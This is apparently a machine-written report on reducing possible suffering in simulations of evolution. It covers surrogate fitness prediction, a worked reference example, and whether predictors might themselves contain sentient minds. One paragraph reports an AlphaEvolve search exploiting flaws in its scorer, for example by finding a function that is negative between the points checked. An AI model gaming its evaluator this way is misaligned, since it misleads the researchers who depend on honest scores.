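# Design measures that reduce suffering in simulations of evolution

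## Where suffering could arise in a simulation of evolution

An evolutionary simulation takes a population through variation, selection and reproduction over many generations. Biologists use them to study processes too slow to watch in nature, and engineers use them to search for designs that nobody knows how to create by hand. The simulated organisms are usually very simple, with a short genome, a few sensors and perhaps a small neural network, and few people think they feel anything.

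In a much more detailed simulation, some organisms might be able to suffer if they had something like the nervous systems of animals. Evolution by natural selection usually produces far more young than survive to breed, so a long run could contain an enormous number of short and unpleasant lives. To avoid this, programmers could, for example, predict how well an organism would do instead of simulating its life, remove it painlessly before it starves, or leave out predators. Each of these measures changes the process being simulated, so each may limit what researchers can learn from it. Little has been written on the subject as a whole. The ethical side comes mostly from work on brain emulation and artificial life (the field that builds and studies lifelike systems in software, robotics and chemistry). The technical side comes from evolutionary computation, genetics and ecology, and many of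 the links between the two sides are inferences.

### The evolutionary loop

A simulation of evolution repeats a cycle of six stages: variation, development, life, fitness evaluation, selection and reproduction. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, ran a simulation with all six stages, in which round predators hunt round prey in a flat, walled world. The program allows at most 450 prey and 50 predators at a time. Each standard run lasted 10.24 million time steps, during which the prey went through 473 to 501 generations. Each creature's brain is a three-layer network with 64 hidden units, so the case for sentience is very weak. But the program is useful for examining where experience would arise if the creatures were more complex.

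Suffering is easy to rule out in the variation stage, because no organism is running yet. A newborn inherits four numbers from its single parent, which set how much reward it gets from eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, and the program adds random noise to each. Even with a genome of a billion letters, the program would only be copying and changing data at this stage.

The next stage is development, where experience could first arise. Kanagawa and Doya's creatures inherit their rewards but none of their parents' skills. Each starts with a random network and learns from scratch by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. A creature with a growing, animal-like brain would pass the onset of sentience, the point from which it might be able to suffer, and much of its learning after that might consist of things going wrong. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation,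 fear is a negative reward for seeing a predator, and such rewards often evolved in the prey. Whether a negative number in a learning rule is anything like an unpleasant feeling is an open question. If it is like one in some more complex creature, that creature would sometimes suffer as it learned.

Most of the experience, good and bad, would presumably come during the life that follows. Kanagawa and Doya's prey lose energy at every step to metabolism and movement, and gain one unit for each item of food they eat. A more detailed organism that gains and loses energy in the same way might feel hunger and exhaustion, and also pleasure in eating.

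Fitness evaluation determines how many offspring an organism or genome gets. Engineers often make it an explicit test that produces a score. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation has no separate test. A creature with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, so its fitness can only be measured by letting it live. An explicit test may still require simulating a life in detail. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that fitness evaluation typically uses the most computation of any part of an evolutionary algorithm, and that a test for intelligence plausibly requires simulating brain development, learning and cognition. The step that uses the most computation is then also the one where sentience might arise.

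Selection may cause almost no suffering or more than any other step of the loop, depending on how the simulation does it. Many engineering programs sort a list of scores and delete the lowest-scoring organisms while none of them is running. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, selection happens through deaths. A creature dies when its energy falls below zero, when a predator catches it, or by chance, with a risk that grows with age. *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (2009) notes that when a digital organism dies, the physical event is a change in the memory that encoded it. The organism might feel a hundred steps of starvation before its death even if it feels nothing when that memory is overwritten.

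Reproduction, the last step, is copying, after which the loop returns to variation. It would add little that an organism could feel unless the organism were complex enough to court, give birth or lose its young.

### Why so many of the lives are short

In a population of constant size, each parent has on average one offspring that goes on to breed, however many it produces. An average of nine therefore do not breed if a parent has ten offspring, and 999 if it has a thousand. Animal Ethics' *Evolutionary reasons why suffering prevails in nature* (2023) bases its explanation on this arithmetic. Natural selection favours traits that help an animal pass on its genes, whether or not they make its life go well. Energy a parent uses to care for its young cannot go towards producing more, so species range from those with a few well-tended offspring to those with thousands of untended eggs. Most strategies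 are closer to the latter. Extra food helps only for a while, since the population grows until food is scarce again.

Many of the surplus young starve, die of disease or are eaten by predators. Horta (2015) points out that some animals suffer a great deal and experience almost no well-being before they die. Kahane, in *Was Evolution Worth It?*, estimates that quadrillions of sentient beings suffered during natural evolution. A faithful simulation would reproduce this pattern.

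How bad the pattern is depends on facts that nobody has established. Animal Ethics itself says that suffering need not prevail in every population or species. Some of the young die as eggs or embryos, perhaps before they can feel. Another argument is that evolution would have reduced the suffering of young animals that are likely to die. It holds that suffering uses the body's resources and serves to make an animal avoid harm, so intense suffering is wasted where the animal can hardly avoid the harm. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* calls this the "Evening Out Argument" and replies that it fails for large categories of animal experience. The reply seems at least partly right, because an infant animal does not have a separate pain system for when it is going to die, and the hunger that drives a survivor to feed will also be present in a sibling that finds no food.

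Selection can work without any of these deaths, because it requires only heritable differences in the number of offspring. In wild populations, those differences usually come from early death, but a programmer can assign offspring by any rule. Most of the opportunities for humane design come from that freedom.

### Which simulations could be sentient

Sentience here means the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, use "sentience" in the same sense and distinguish it from consciousness in general, which only requires that there be something it is like to be the creature. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), philosophers generally treat the ability to feel valenced states such as pain as sufficient for moral status, meaning that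 others have obligations towards the being. But that ability may not be necessary for moral status. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel describe a thought experiment by David Chalmers about a being that perceives and reasons consciously but feels neither pleasure nor pain, and that arguably still matters morally. Such a being could also evolve in a simulation, and a measure of suffering would not detect it.

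Nobody knows which simulations, if any, would be sentient. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel describe theories of consciousness ranging from the most liberal, on which some artificial systems may already be conscious, to the most conservative, on which none ever will be. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call the debates over consciousness and moral status "far from settled". In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad considers simulations of large societies, with tens of thousands of interacting minds or more. He estimates a chance of about 60% that such simulations with conscious minds in them will become feasible, provided that technical progress does not stop in the next century. If they become feasible, he estimates a chance of about 40% that people will run them on a large scale without believing that anyone inside is conscious.

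Watching the organisms would be of limited help in detecting suffering. In one of Kanagawa and Doya's runs, the prey split into two lineages, and members of one learned to turn sharply away from nearby predators. A very small network and a negative weight were enough to produce this behaviour, which looks like fear to an observer. The same behaviour in a more complex organism would therefore be weak evidence of fear unless something about its inner workings supported that interpretation.

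An emulation copies the function of a biological nervous system into software. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and suggests judging their treatment by analogy with the original animals. The principle, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is that researchers should assume an emulation may have all the mental properties of the creature it copies, and treat it accordingly. For example, a researcher who would not do something to a laboratory mouse should not do it to an emulated mouse.

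Sandberg's wording does not directly cover simulated evolution, because an emulated mouse has an original, while an organism that evolved inside a computer has none and may be built unlike anything alive. The natural extension is to find the real animal whose nervous system works most similarly and grant the simulated organism whatever one grants that animal. This works tolerably for a simulation that deliberately imitates fish or insects, but badly for one in which evolution has produced organisms that don't closely resemble any real animal.

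Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend a different rule, the "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", which Schwitzgebel had earlier worked out with Mara Garza. Under this policy, people should avoid creating AI systems when it is unclear whether those systems would deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings. An engineer who builds one system at a time can follow this rule, though it is demanding. The rule is harder to apply to gradual evolution, because a run that starts with creatures nobody worries about and ends with a mind like ours has to pass through creatures whose moral status is unclear, and this stage may last a great many generations. Taken strictly, the policy therefore seems to forbid evolving such a mind in detail, but to allow a simulation that stops at something like an insect.

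### What the simulation is for

A measure can reduce a simulation's scientific value by introducing error, lowering precision or eliminating phenomena. How much these losses matter depends on the simulation's purpose, so a measure that ruins a simulation for one purpose can be harmless for another.

Some people would simulate evolution to obtain a capable design or mind. Shulman and Bostrom examine whether engineers could produce human-level intelligence by repeating natural selection's work on computers. They conclude that a straightforward repetition is far beyond reach, and that feasibility depends on how much of nature's inefficiency an engineer could avoid. Several of the inefficiencies they list are also sources of suffering. Very deadly environments make intelligence less valuable, because a short-lived animal has little time to benefit from learning. Much selection also goes into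 contests between parasites and immune systems, which have nothing to do with thinking. They find it plausible that an artificial environment, quite unlike that of our ancestors, would do better. They are concerned with the amount of computation needed, not welfare, but if they are right, someone who only wants the finished mind loses little by leaving out famine and disease, and may even gain. They consider the objection that general intelligence needs a world as rich and dangerous as the one that produced ours, but doubt that the best environment is the one that mimics nature most closely. The novelist Greg Egan has objected to evolving minds at all, because of what the failures along the way would go through.

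A second use is to estimate the spread of outcomes. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to know what values intelligent species tend to arrive at, since it may one day have to trade or fight with some of them. It would replay evolution many times and examine the distribution of results. The individual lives of background animals hardly matter for this purpose, provided that the statistics are accurate, and Drescher suggests that the simulator could run the civilisation of interest in detail and fill in the surrounding ecology with less computation. But the simulator does need many runs. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs, and four times as many lives if every run is detailed.

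Other researchers want to understand evolutionary dynamics, such as how cooperation arises, why lineages split, and how predators affect their prey over five hundred generations. Drescher treats this as the demanding case, because the interactions between organisms are the object of study and replacing them with statistics would defeat the purpose. Kanagawa and Doya, for example, wanted to know how pressure from predators shapes fear. They couldn't have learned this from a simulation that removed the predators and copied in a plausible number of survivors. Drescher estimates that one replay of 500 million years at the level of neurons would involve about 10³⁸ organism-seconds of potential experience.

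A study of dynamics seldom needs to simulate every detail of every life. A biologist studying herding, for example, may need the chase but not the last two minutes of the kill. Designers can ask which phenomena each measure would remove from the simulation, and whether anyone planned to study them.

### From artificial life to the three Rs

People raised concerns about simulated organisms before any simulation plausibly warranted them. In 2000, Mark Bedau and colleagues published a list of open problems in artificial life, which included establishing ethical principles for the field, among them the responsible treatment of newly created life forms. In *A case for investigating the ethics of artificial life*, Thiel, Bergmann and Grey (2003) took up the treatment of these life forms and found almost no research on it. They asked whether people should refrain from creating creatures that can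 suffer if some suffering is to be expected in their world, and at what point the harm to the creatures outweighs the benefits.

The most useful part of Thiel and colleagues' argument draws on theology. In stories from Job to *Frankenstein*, a creature reproaches its maker for needless suffering. Thiel and colleagues find common ground between this reproach and the traditional replies to it: whoever makes a world with sentient beings in it has an obligation to avoid or at least minimise their suffering. The usual defence of the maker is that a rich world with free individuals cannot exist without the potential for evils. They remark that artificial life offers a chance to test some of these arguments empirically. Comparing a harsh simulation with a gentler one would be such a test. If the gentler one yields the same adaptations, the defence fails for that case.

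They also suggested that ethics committees might have to review some artificial-life research, as they do animal research, if good reasons emerged for taking the creatures' interests seriously. Until then, they thought periodic checks on the state of the field might be enough.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel returned to the subject two decades later and went further on what makers owe their creations. In their view, a creature's standing is no lower because we made it. If anything, we owe it more, as a parent does a child or an owner a pet, because we have deliberately put a dependent being in a vulnerable position without its consent. They also find it troubling to suggest that software organisms matter less individually because they are easy to copy, since the same reasoning could make some humans look replaceable. This has some practical relevance to simulations of evolution, where a programmer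 who saves a copy of every genome may feel that nothing is lost when an organism starves, even though the copy does nothing for that organism.

British researchers who experiment on animals must hold licences and follow the three Rs. Replacement means preferring methods that use no animals. Reduction means getting comparable information from fewer animals. Refinement means using methods that lessen pain and distress and improve the animals' welfare, such as painkillers or better housing. In a short draft, *The Interests of Digital Minds* (2018), Bostrom suggested that something like the three Rs should perhaps also guide research on some types of digital creatures. He added that researchers can't simply carry the rules over, because digital minds may differ from animals in many ways, and that these differences will bring new opportunities as well as new problems. Researchers can edit a simulated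 animal's pain system between one time step and the next, which is impossible with a living animal.

Bostrom answers the objection that we do not know whether such creatures feel with an example of two pest exterminators about to fumigate a sealed building. One hears what may be a knock from inside, and the other says that since they cannot be sure, they may as well start. Bostrom's point is that uncertainty is a reason to take precautions, especially those that require little effort and few resources. The example is less helpful when precautions are more demanding, as some will be in a study of evolutionary dynamics.

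In animal research, replacement often means using a computer model instead of an animal. Thiel and colleagues noticed that this no longer solves the problem if the model becomes complex enough to matter morally. In simulations of evolution, replacement therefore has to happen inside the simulation, by using a calculation that contains nobody in place of a detailed simulated life.

### The reference example

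This report compares measures by applying them to an invented simulation with round numbers. Each generation starts with 100,000 organisms. Of these, 90,000 starve or are killed by predators at time step 30. The other 10,000 live to step 100, breed, and leave the simulation, and their offspring form the next generation. The report counts time lived in life-steps, where one life-step is one time step lived by one organism.

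| | Organisms per generation | Steps lived by each | Life-steps per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die early | 90,000 | 30 | 2,700,000 |
| Live to breed | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 37 on average | 3,700,000 |

Over 1,000 generations, this comes to 3.7 billion life-steps and 90 million early deaths. Organisms that never breed account for 73% of the time lived. If a reliable average takes twenty runs, the totals rise to 74 billion life-steps and 1.8 billion early deaths.

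Life-steps alone do not measure suffering, since a step may be pleasant, or the organism may feel nothing at all. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, describing how utilitarians weigh interests, list the "intensity, duration, and probability" of a being's pleasure or pain. Adapting that list gives a rough measure of exposure, though the formula is an inference from their description and not one they propose:

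E = Σᵢ pᵢ × dᵢ × sᵢ

The sum runs over all organisms i. pᵢ is the probability that organism i is sentient, dᵢ is the number of life-steps in which it would suffer, and sᵢ is the average intensity of that suffering on some agreed scale. If the intensity changes during a life, one adds up the intensities at each step.

Suppose that each organism has a 10% chance of being sentient and that every life-step carries suffering of intensity 1. Exposure is then 370,000 units per generation. Now suppose that dying early takes the last two steps of life and is twenty times as bad as ordinary existence, while the breeders leave painlessly. Exposure rises to 712,000 units, and dying accounts for 360,000 of them, about half, although it takes up only 180,000 life-steps, under 5% of the total. A measure that eliminated only painful deaths would therefore look trivial if judged by life-steps but very good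 if judged by exposure. Which judgement is closer to the truth depends on how intense the suffering is, which nobody can yet measure.

The probability of sentience, p, is even harder to know, but it often matters less. If a measure doesn't change how the organisms are built, it doesn't change p, so it removes the same proportion of exposure whether p is 1% or, on the strictest reading of Sandberg's principle, as high as for the corresponding animal. Whether the reduction is worth a given scientific loss does depend on p. The value of p also affects the ranking of measures when some of them work by making organisms simpler, and therefore less likely to be sentient.

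In this formula, replacement removes detailed lives from the sum or lowers p, reduction cuts the number of organisms or the steps they live, and refinement lowers s. The formula counts only suffering, so an empty simulation and a happy one get the same score. It also adds up harms across individuals, which many people reject. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel discuss a rights-based view alongside the utilitarian one. On a view of that kind, some ways of treating a sentient creature may be wrong however small its share of the total.

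## Predicting fitness instead of letting organisms live

Selection needs a fitness score for each organism, but a program can predict that score instead of simulating the organism's life. It makes the prediction with a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little computation to run. Engineers adopted surrogate models to save computation, because some fitness tests take hours or days and an evolutionary search may need thousands of them. The field was already more than a decade old when Jin (2011) reviewed it in *Surrogate-assisted evolutionary computation*. Surrogate models may also reduce suffering if the organisms are sentient, because fewer lives are simulated.

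### How the method works

Most versions follow the same cycle:

1. Run the full lives of a small, varied set of organisms and record how well each one does.
2. Fit a model that predicts fitness from the genome.
3. Produce many new genomes by mutation and recombination, and score them all with the model.
4. Choose a few of them for a full life, favouring those with a high predicted fitness and those about which the model is unsure.
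5. Add the new results to the data, refit the model, and go back to step 3.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018), in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, used a Gaussian process as the model. It assumes that similar genomes have similar fitness, and it measures similarity with a formula such as

k(x, x′) = exp(−½‖x − x′‖²)

Here x and x′ are two genomes written as lists of numbers, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. The similarity k is 1 for identical genomes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a genome x that nobody has tried, the model gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ:

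μ(x) = **k**ᵀK⁻¹**f**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**

The list **f** holds the known fitness of each organism that has lived, K is the table of similarities between every pair of those organisms, and **k** lists the similarity of the new genome to each of them. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of past results. Gaier and colleagues then rank candidates by an "upper confidence bound":

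UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

The number κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a candidate's favour. Suppose only one organism has lived, and its fitness was 2 units above average. A genome at distance 1 from it has a predicted fitness of 1.2 above average and an uncertainty of 0.8. At distance 3, the prediction is almost exactly average and the uncertainty is 1.0. If κ is 1, the nearer genome scores higher, at 2.0 against 1.0. If κ is 6 or more, the distant one scores higher, because its fitness might be very high and testing it would give the model more information.

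κ has a welfare side that doesn't arise in engineering. Most large departures from a working body plan are presumably worse than the original, so an organism that lives because the model is unsure about it may well have a bad life. A designer could lower κ, or subtract a term for the suffering that a candidate's life is likely to contain. Either change would leave the model more ignorant of unusual forms.

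### How many evaluations it saves

Gaier and colleagues tested the method on the cross-sections of aircraft wings. They wanted a low-drag design for each combination of two features, the height of the wing's highest point and its position along the wing. Their program used 1,000 simulated tests, 50 to start with and then ten at a time. MAP-Elites, the same kind of search without a surrogate, did not find designs of similar quality even with 100,000 tests, 100 times as many. When the researchers checked their program's final designs in the simulator, 90% of the surrogate's drag predictions were within 5% of the true value.

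Wings are well suited to surrogate models because ten numbers describe the whole shape and similar shapes tend to behave similarly. The program can also read the two features directly from the design. Gaier and colleagues point out that in evolutionary robotics the interesting features are often behaviours that appear only during evaluation, so a surrogate would have to predict them as well.

More recent results are less dramatic. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs that predict how well a design will do, and evolved these predictors alongside the designs. They compared this with a search that evolved only the designs, and counted the real evaluations needed to reach 99% of that search's final improvement.

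| Task | Designs only | With evolved predictors | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of batteries | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average saving was 59%, with three runs per method on each task. The range matters more than the average for anyone planning a humane simulation, because it shows how hard the saving is to predict.

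A program that evolves robot bodies usually has to train a controller for each body before it can score it. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that this training often takes days for complex tasks. The training is the part of the process that most resembles a young animal's life, and a surrogate model can skip it by predicting the body's final performance. In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved soft robots built from a five-by-five grid of blocks on 30 tasks, training only 100 to 300 bodies per task. They compared a predictor that relies on similar bodies that have already been trained with a large pretrained model called TabPFN. The first did better on 20 tasks when training and prediction alternated, while TabPFN did better on 19 when all the training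 came first. Which predictor avoids more training therefore depends on whether the training alternates with prediction or comes before it.

A score that doesn't depend on a single life may in one respect be a better basis for selection than the life itself. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) compares two ways of evolving robots. In one, bodies and controllers evolved together, so a good body could score badly because its controller had not yet adapted to it. In the other, the program looked up an estimate of each body's true fitness. Over 100 repetitions, the second method consistently found near-optimal bodies and used less computation. However, such estimates are not normally available, and obtaining them would require simulating many lives.

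How accurate does a predictor have to be? Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, studied this on six standard mathematical test problems. They defined accuracy as the chance that the predictor correctly says which of two candidates is better, so 0.5 is a coin toss. To control it, they computed the true answer and then reversed it with a chosen probability. (This would spare nobody in a sentient simulation, since the program still evaluates every candidate.) They found:

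- If the predictor only decides which offspring get a real test, a coin toss is no better than having no predictor, and every increase in accuracy helps.
- If the most promising half get a real test and the rest compete on their predicted scores, accuracy above about 0.7 makes little further difference.
- If the population evolves on predictions alone for 30 generations before one real test, the plateau starts at about 0.8. At 0.5, this was usually worse than using no predictor, because the errors accumulated.

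A mediocre predictor can therefore be good enough for a search. However, Hanawa and colleagues warn that they kept accuracy the same across the search space. A real predictor is more accurate for organisms similar to those it has data on.

### Evolving programs instead of organisms

Some evolutionary systems need no organisms. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to them. An automatic test runs and scores each new program, and the system adds promising ones to a database that it draws on for the next round. The test can be a cascade, in which a program faces harder problems only if it does well on easier ones. This process includes variation, selection and inheritance, but a program that fails only gets a low score.

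AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which had stood for 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of samples from the language model were enough, whereas their earlier system, FunSearch, used millions. The method does not depend on one company's software, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. But *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that hard problems may take thousands of evaluations before any real gain appears, so it remains important that tests need little compute and do no harm.

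This is an alternative for someone who wants an algorithm and doesn't care how evolution produced it. Its main limitation is that a machine must be able to grade the result. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, but their test function can train and evaluate a whole machine-learning model. If the task were to design a virtual animal's brain and the test let the animal live, the test function would again be simulating organisms. The language model itself might also be conscious on some theories, but that concern isn't specific to evolution.

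### Savings in the reference example

Suppose a surrogate scores all 100,000 genomes in each generation of the reference example, and only 5,000 of them go on to live. At an average of 37 steps each, these organisms live for a total of 185,000 steps instead of 3.7 million, so exposure falls by 95%. Over 1,000 generations, early deaths fall from 90 million to 4.5 million. With a reduction of 59%, the average across Liu and colleagues' five tasks, 40,900 organisms would live in each generation, for a total of about 1.5 million steps.

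If the surrogate works, the average of 37 steps is too low, because the surrogate will favour organisms that survive. If all 5,000 reached step 100 and bred, they would live 500,000 steps, a reduction of only 86%, which is less than a lottery would achieve. But none would die early. If the last two steps before an early death are twenty times as bad as ordinary life, as assumed earlier, exposure would fall by 93%, from 712,000 to 50,000 units. A real run would probably fall between these cases, since some of the 5,000 would be chosen to live because their predicted fitness was uncertain.

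Evolving the population on predictions for longer stretches means that even fewer organisms have to live. If 5,000 organisms lived in every thirtieth generation and none lived in the others, about 165,000 would live over the whole run instead of 100 million, a reduction of 99.8%. Fitness in the generations between would then be an extrapolation.

The calculation leaves out the competitors and predators that affect an organism's success. With only 5,000 organisms in a habitat meant for 100,000, each would find far more food than usual. The program would have to represent the missing organisms in some simpler form, or its fitness measurements would be wrong.

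### How predictions go wrong

A search guided by a surrogate favors the genomes with the highest predicted fitness. Some of these are good, but the surrogate overestimates others. Han and colleagues use the term "false optima" for the result, in which the population converges on a region that looks promising only because the surrogate has no data there. Selecting more strongly for high predictions also selects for larger errors. If the surrogate's errors vary as much as true fitness does, and independently of it, a candidate with a predicted fitness 4 units above average is really only about 2 units above average.

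Liu and colleagues demonstrated this using other researchers' brightness measurements for many variants of a fluorescent protein. They trained a predictor on variants close to the natural protein, then used it to guide a search without updating it. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6, while the measured brightness of the chosen variants fell to about 2.9. An evolutionary biologist who saw only the predictions would have reported steady adaptation even though the population's brightness was falling.

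Exact tests do not fully prevent this. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the scorer instead of solving the problem. For example, a scorer might test whether a function is positive by checking only certain points, and the search would find a function that is negative between them.

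As a safeguard, Liu and colleagues use predictions only to choose which candidates get a real evaluation, and a design must pass that evaluation before it enters the breeding population. Their program also occasionally evaluates unranked candidates, in case all the predictors are wrong in the same way. In the reference example, this rule would reduce the number of parents from 10,000 to the 5,000 that had lived. In a smaller breeding population, chance has more influence on which genes spread. Letting organisms breed on a predicted score instead keeps the population large, but the model's mistakes then affect which genes are passed on. A separate measure, statistical correction with a sample of detailed lives, can help estimate how large those mistakes are.

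Surrogates can misjudge novel forms even when the search isn't exploiting their errors. *Green Optimization* (2026) reports that surrogates trained on small datasets predicted badly in regions the search had not yet explored. Versions with large datasets kept their errors low, but they began to use the surrogate only after 8,200 evaluations. If each evaluation were a life, 8,200 organisms would have lived before the surrogate replaced any.

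Models also differ in how they fail. Han and colleagues found that TabPFN predicts something close to the average for candidates unlike its training data. A radial basis function network, an older type of model, makes more extreme predictions the further a candidate is from its training data. On one set of five large problems, TabPFN was more accurate in most of their checks, but the search did worse with it on all five because the older model's extreme predictions led the search to explore more. So a designer can't choose a surrogate by accuracy alone. In a simulation of evolution, a model like TabPFN would predict mediocre fitness for the first animal with a new sense organ, and the simulation would discard the animal without letting it live.

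The last difficulty is that fitness itself changes. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) argues that evolution is not in general optimisation, because the objective changes along with the population, and describes fitness as a "seascape" instead of a landscape. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) explains that when rivals evolve together, the same strategy's score changes with the mix of rivals. Even a real evaluation is only a sample, which *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes as an estimate of performance against another population that is itself evolving. A surrogate fitted to prey from generation 100 may therefore be wrong about identical prey in generation 200, when the predators are faster.

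*Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design* (2026) includes a small test, repeated 100 times, in which the best solution shifted every ten steps during a fifty-step search. Combining three surrogates worked no better than using one, and neither method coped with the shifts. Discarding old data could help, but then more organisms have to live each time the model is refitted. This should be less of a problem in the reference example, because 5,000 organisms live in every generation and face the rivals of their own time. If 5,000 lives are enough to fit a model, one fitted only to the latest group is never more than one generation out of date.

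Another option is to predict m(i, j), the result when organism i meets organism j, instead of predicting fitness directly. The fitness of i is then the average of m(i, j) over its current rivals. When the mix of rivals changes, the program only has to recalculate the average, because the predictions of single encounters remain valid. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (2024) similarly estimates interactions from the organisms' ancestry. Predicting encounters helps when familiar types become more or less common, but not when a new type of predator is unlike anything in the data. Fitness also often depends on interactions among more than two organisms, as when a herd confuses an attacker.

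### What each purpose loses

Someone who only wants a capable final design loses the least from predicting fitness, because a few real tests at the end will show whether the design works. The surrogate may steer the search away from an unusual design that would have been better, and nobody would find out. But given the results on wings and on Liu and colleagues' tasks, a search with a surrogate will often do better than one without it that uses the same number of lives.

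Estimating the spread of outcomes is riskier, because the surrogate's errors do not cancel out. Suppose that a certain kind of intelligence would evolve in 30% of detailed runs but in only 20% of runs that use a surrogate, because the surrogate underestimates the fitness of strange intermediate forms. Twenty surrogate runs might give an estimate of 20% with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the true figure would still be plausible. Two thousand runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 points and make the true figure seem implausible, because more runs reduce chance variation but not bias. A surrogate whose predictions for unfamiliar organisms are skewed towards the average will be especially poor at estimating rare outcomes, which may be what the researcher most wants to know about.

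In studies of evolutionary dynamics, replacing lives with predictions can lose almost everything the study was meant to find. Kanagawa and Doya wanted to find out which inherited rewards help prey survive among predators. A surrogate could make predictions only after learning that relationship from earlier simulated lives. It would probably also have missed the split into two lineages if no earlier run had contained one. Before the main study, a researcher could still use a surrogate to find which amounts of food and numbers of predators are likely to produce an interesting result, then simulate detailed lives only under those conditions. Predictors based on an organism's early development may lose less, because part of the life is still simulated.

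### Could the predictor contain a mind?

These reductions in suffering all assume that the predictor contains no sentient beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Nonperson Predicates* (December 2008) gives a reason to doubt this. He considers an AI that tries to predict human behaviour as accurately as possible. Astronomers predicted the planets well only when they began to model their movements moment by moment, and he suspects that predicting people well also requires this kind of modelling. The best model of why a person talks about having experiences might be a simulation detailed enough to have them. The AI might create millions of such models as hypotheses, and each would die when the AI discarded it. Similarly, a surrogate that perfectly predicts the lives of sentient animals could still be simulating animals that have experiences, even if the program appears to have stopped simulating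 them.

Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that a predictor leaves out too much detail to be conscious. He says this would be very convenient if true, "but how the hell do you know that?" Even if part of a model is labeled "abstract", it is still a working part of a computation, and the whole computation may be sentient.

Yudkowsky's proposed solution is a test he calls a nonperson predicate. It must return 1 for every computation that is a person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 therefore guarantees that the computation is not a person, while a 1 means only that it might be. The test does not need a full theory of consciousness, because it can reject any number of harmless programs as long as it never approves a person. Yudkowsky hoped that a simple test could quickly approve most of the models an AI needs, but he admitted that he had no nontrivial example. A LessWrong commenter,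 butnaru, adds that the test must not itself create minds while it examines a program.

Simulated evolution needs an even stricter test, one for sentience that rejects anything that might feel. A mouse is not a person on most definitions, so a test for persons could approve a program that contains a suffering mouse. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asks whether personhood is all or nothing, and another suggests that the feeling of pleasure may be what matters, with persons as mere containers for it.

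Still, the objection is much weaker against a fitness predictor than against a model of human conversation, because a fitness predictor only has to produce one number, while Yudkowsky's AI has to reproduce in detail what a person says and does. The Gaussian process described above compares a genome with past genomes and adds up their weighted scores. It has no body, no surroundings and no sequence of states that corresponds to the steps of a life. A reasonable argument that it isn't sentient is that almost any theory that counted it as sentient would also count ordinary spreadsheets. A predicate that approved only weighted sums of past scores would be crude, but it would still allow a fitness prediction method that works.

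The objection also depends on the predictor being extremely accurate, which a search may not need. In Hanawa and colleagues' experiments, two of the three strategies did nearly as well when 70% to 80% of comparisons were right as when all of them were. A designer can therefore forbid any predictor that steps through an organism's life and accept the lower accuracy. This option is less attractive for the other two purposes, because an error that barely slows a search can distort an estimate or hide the phenomenon under study.

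The risk is greatest when a program can write its own predictors. In Liu and colleagues' system, the language model can write equations, rules or rough simulations, and the system keeps the predictors that rank designs best. This is harmless for batteries, but if the designs were animals, selecting for accuracy could favour a predictor that simulates a small, simplified animal and records what happens to it. Nobody would have decided to build that simulation, and the researchers might not notice it unless they read the code.

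The number of predictions also matters, because a program makes far more predictions than it runs lives. In the reference example, the surrogate removes about 3.5 million life-steps per generation and makes 100,000 predictions, so each prediction would have to create as much expected suffering as 35 life-steps, nearly an entire average life, to cancel out the saving. But predictions take little compute, so a program may make many more of them. If it scored ten million genomes per generation, the break-even point would fall to about a third of a life-step per prediction, and a predictor with even a slight chance of feeling something could do more harm than the lives it replaced.

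## Simulating unobserved lives in less detail

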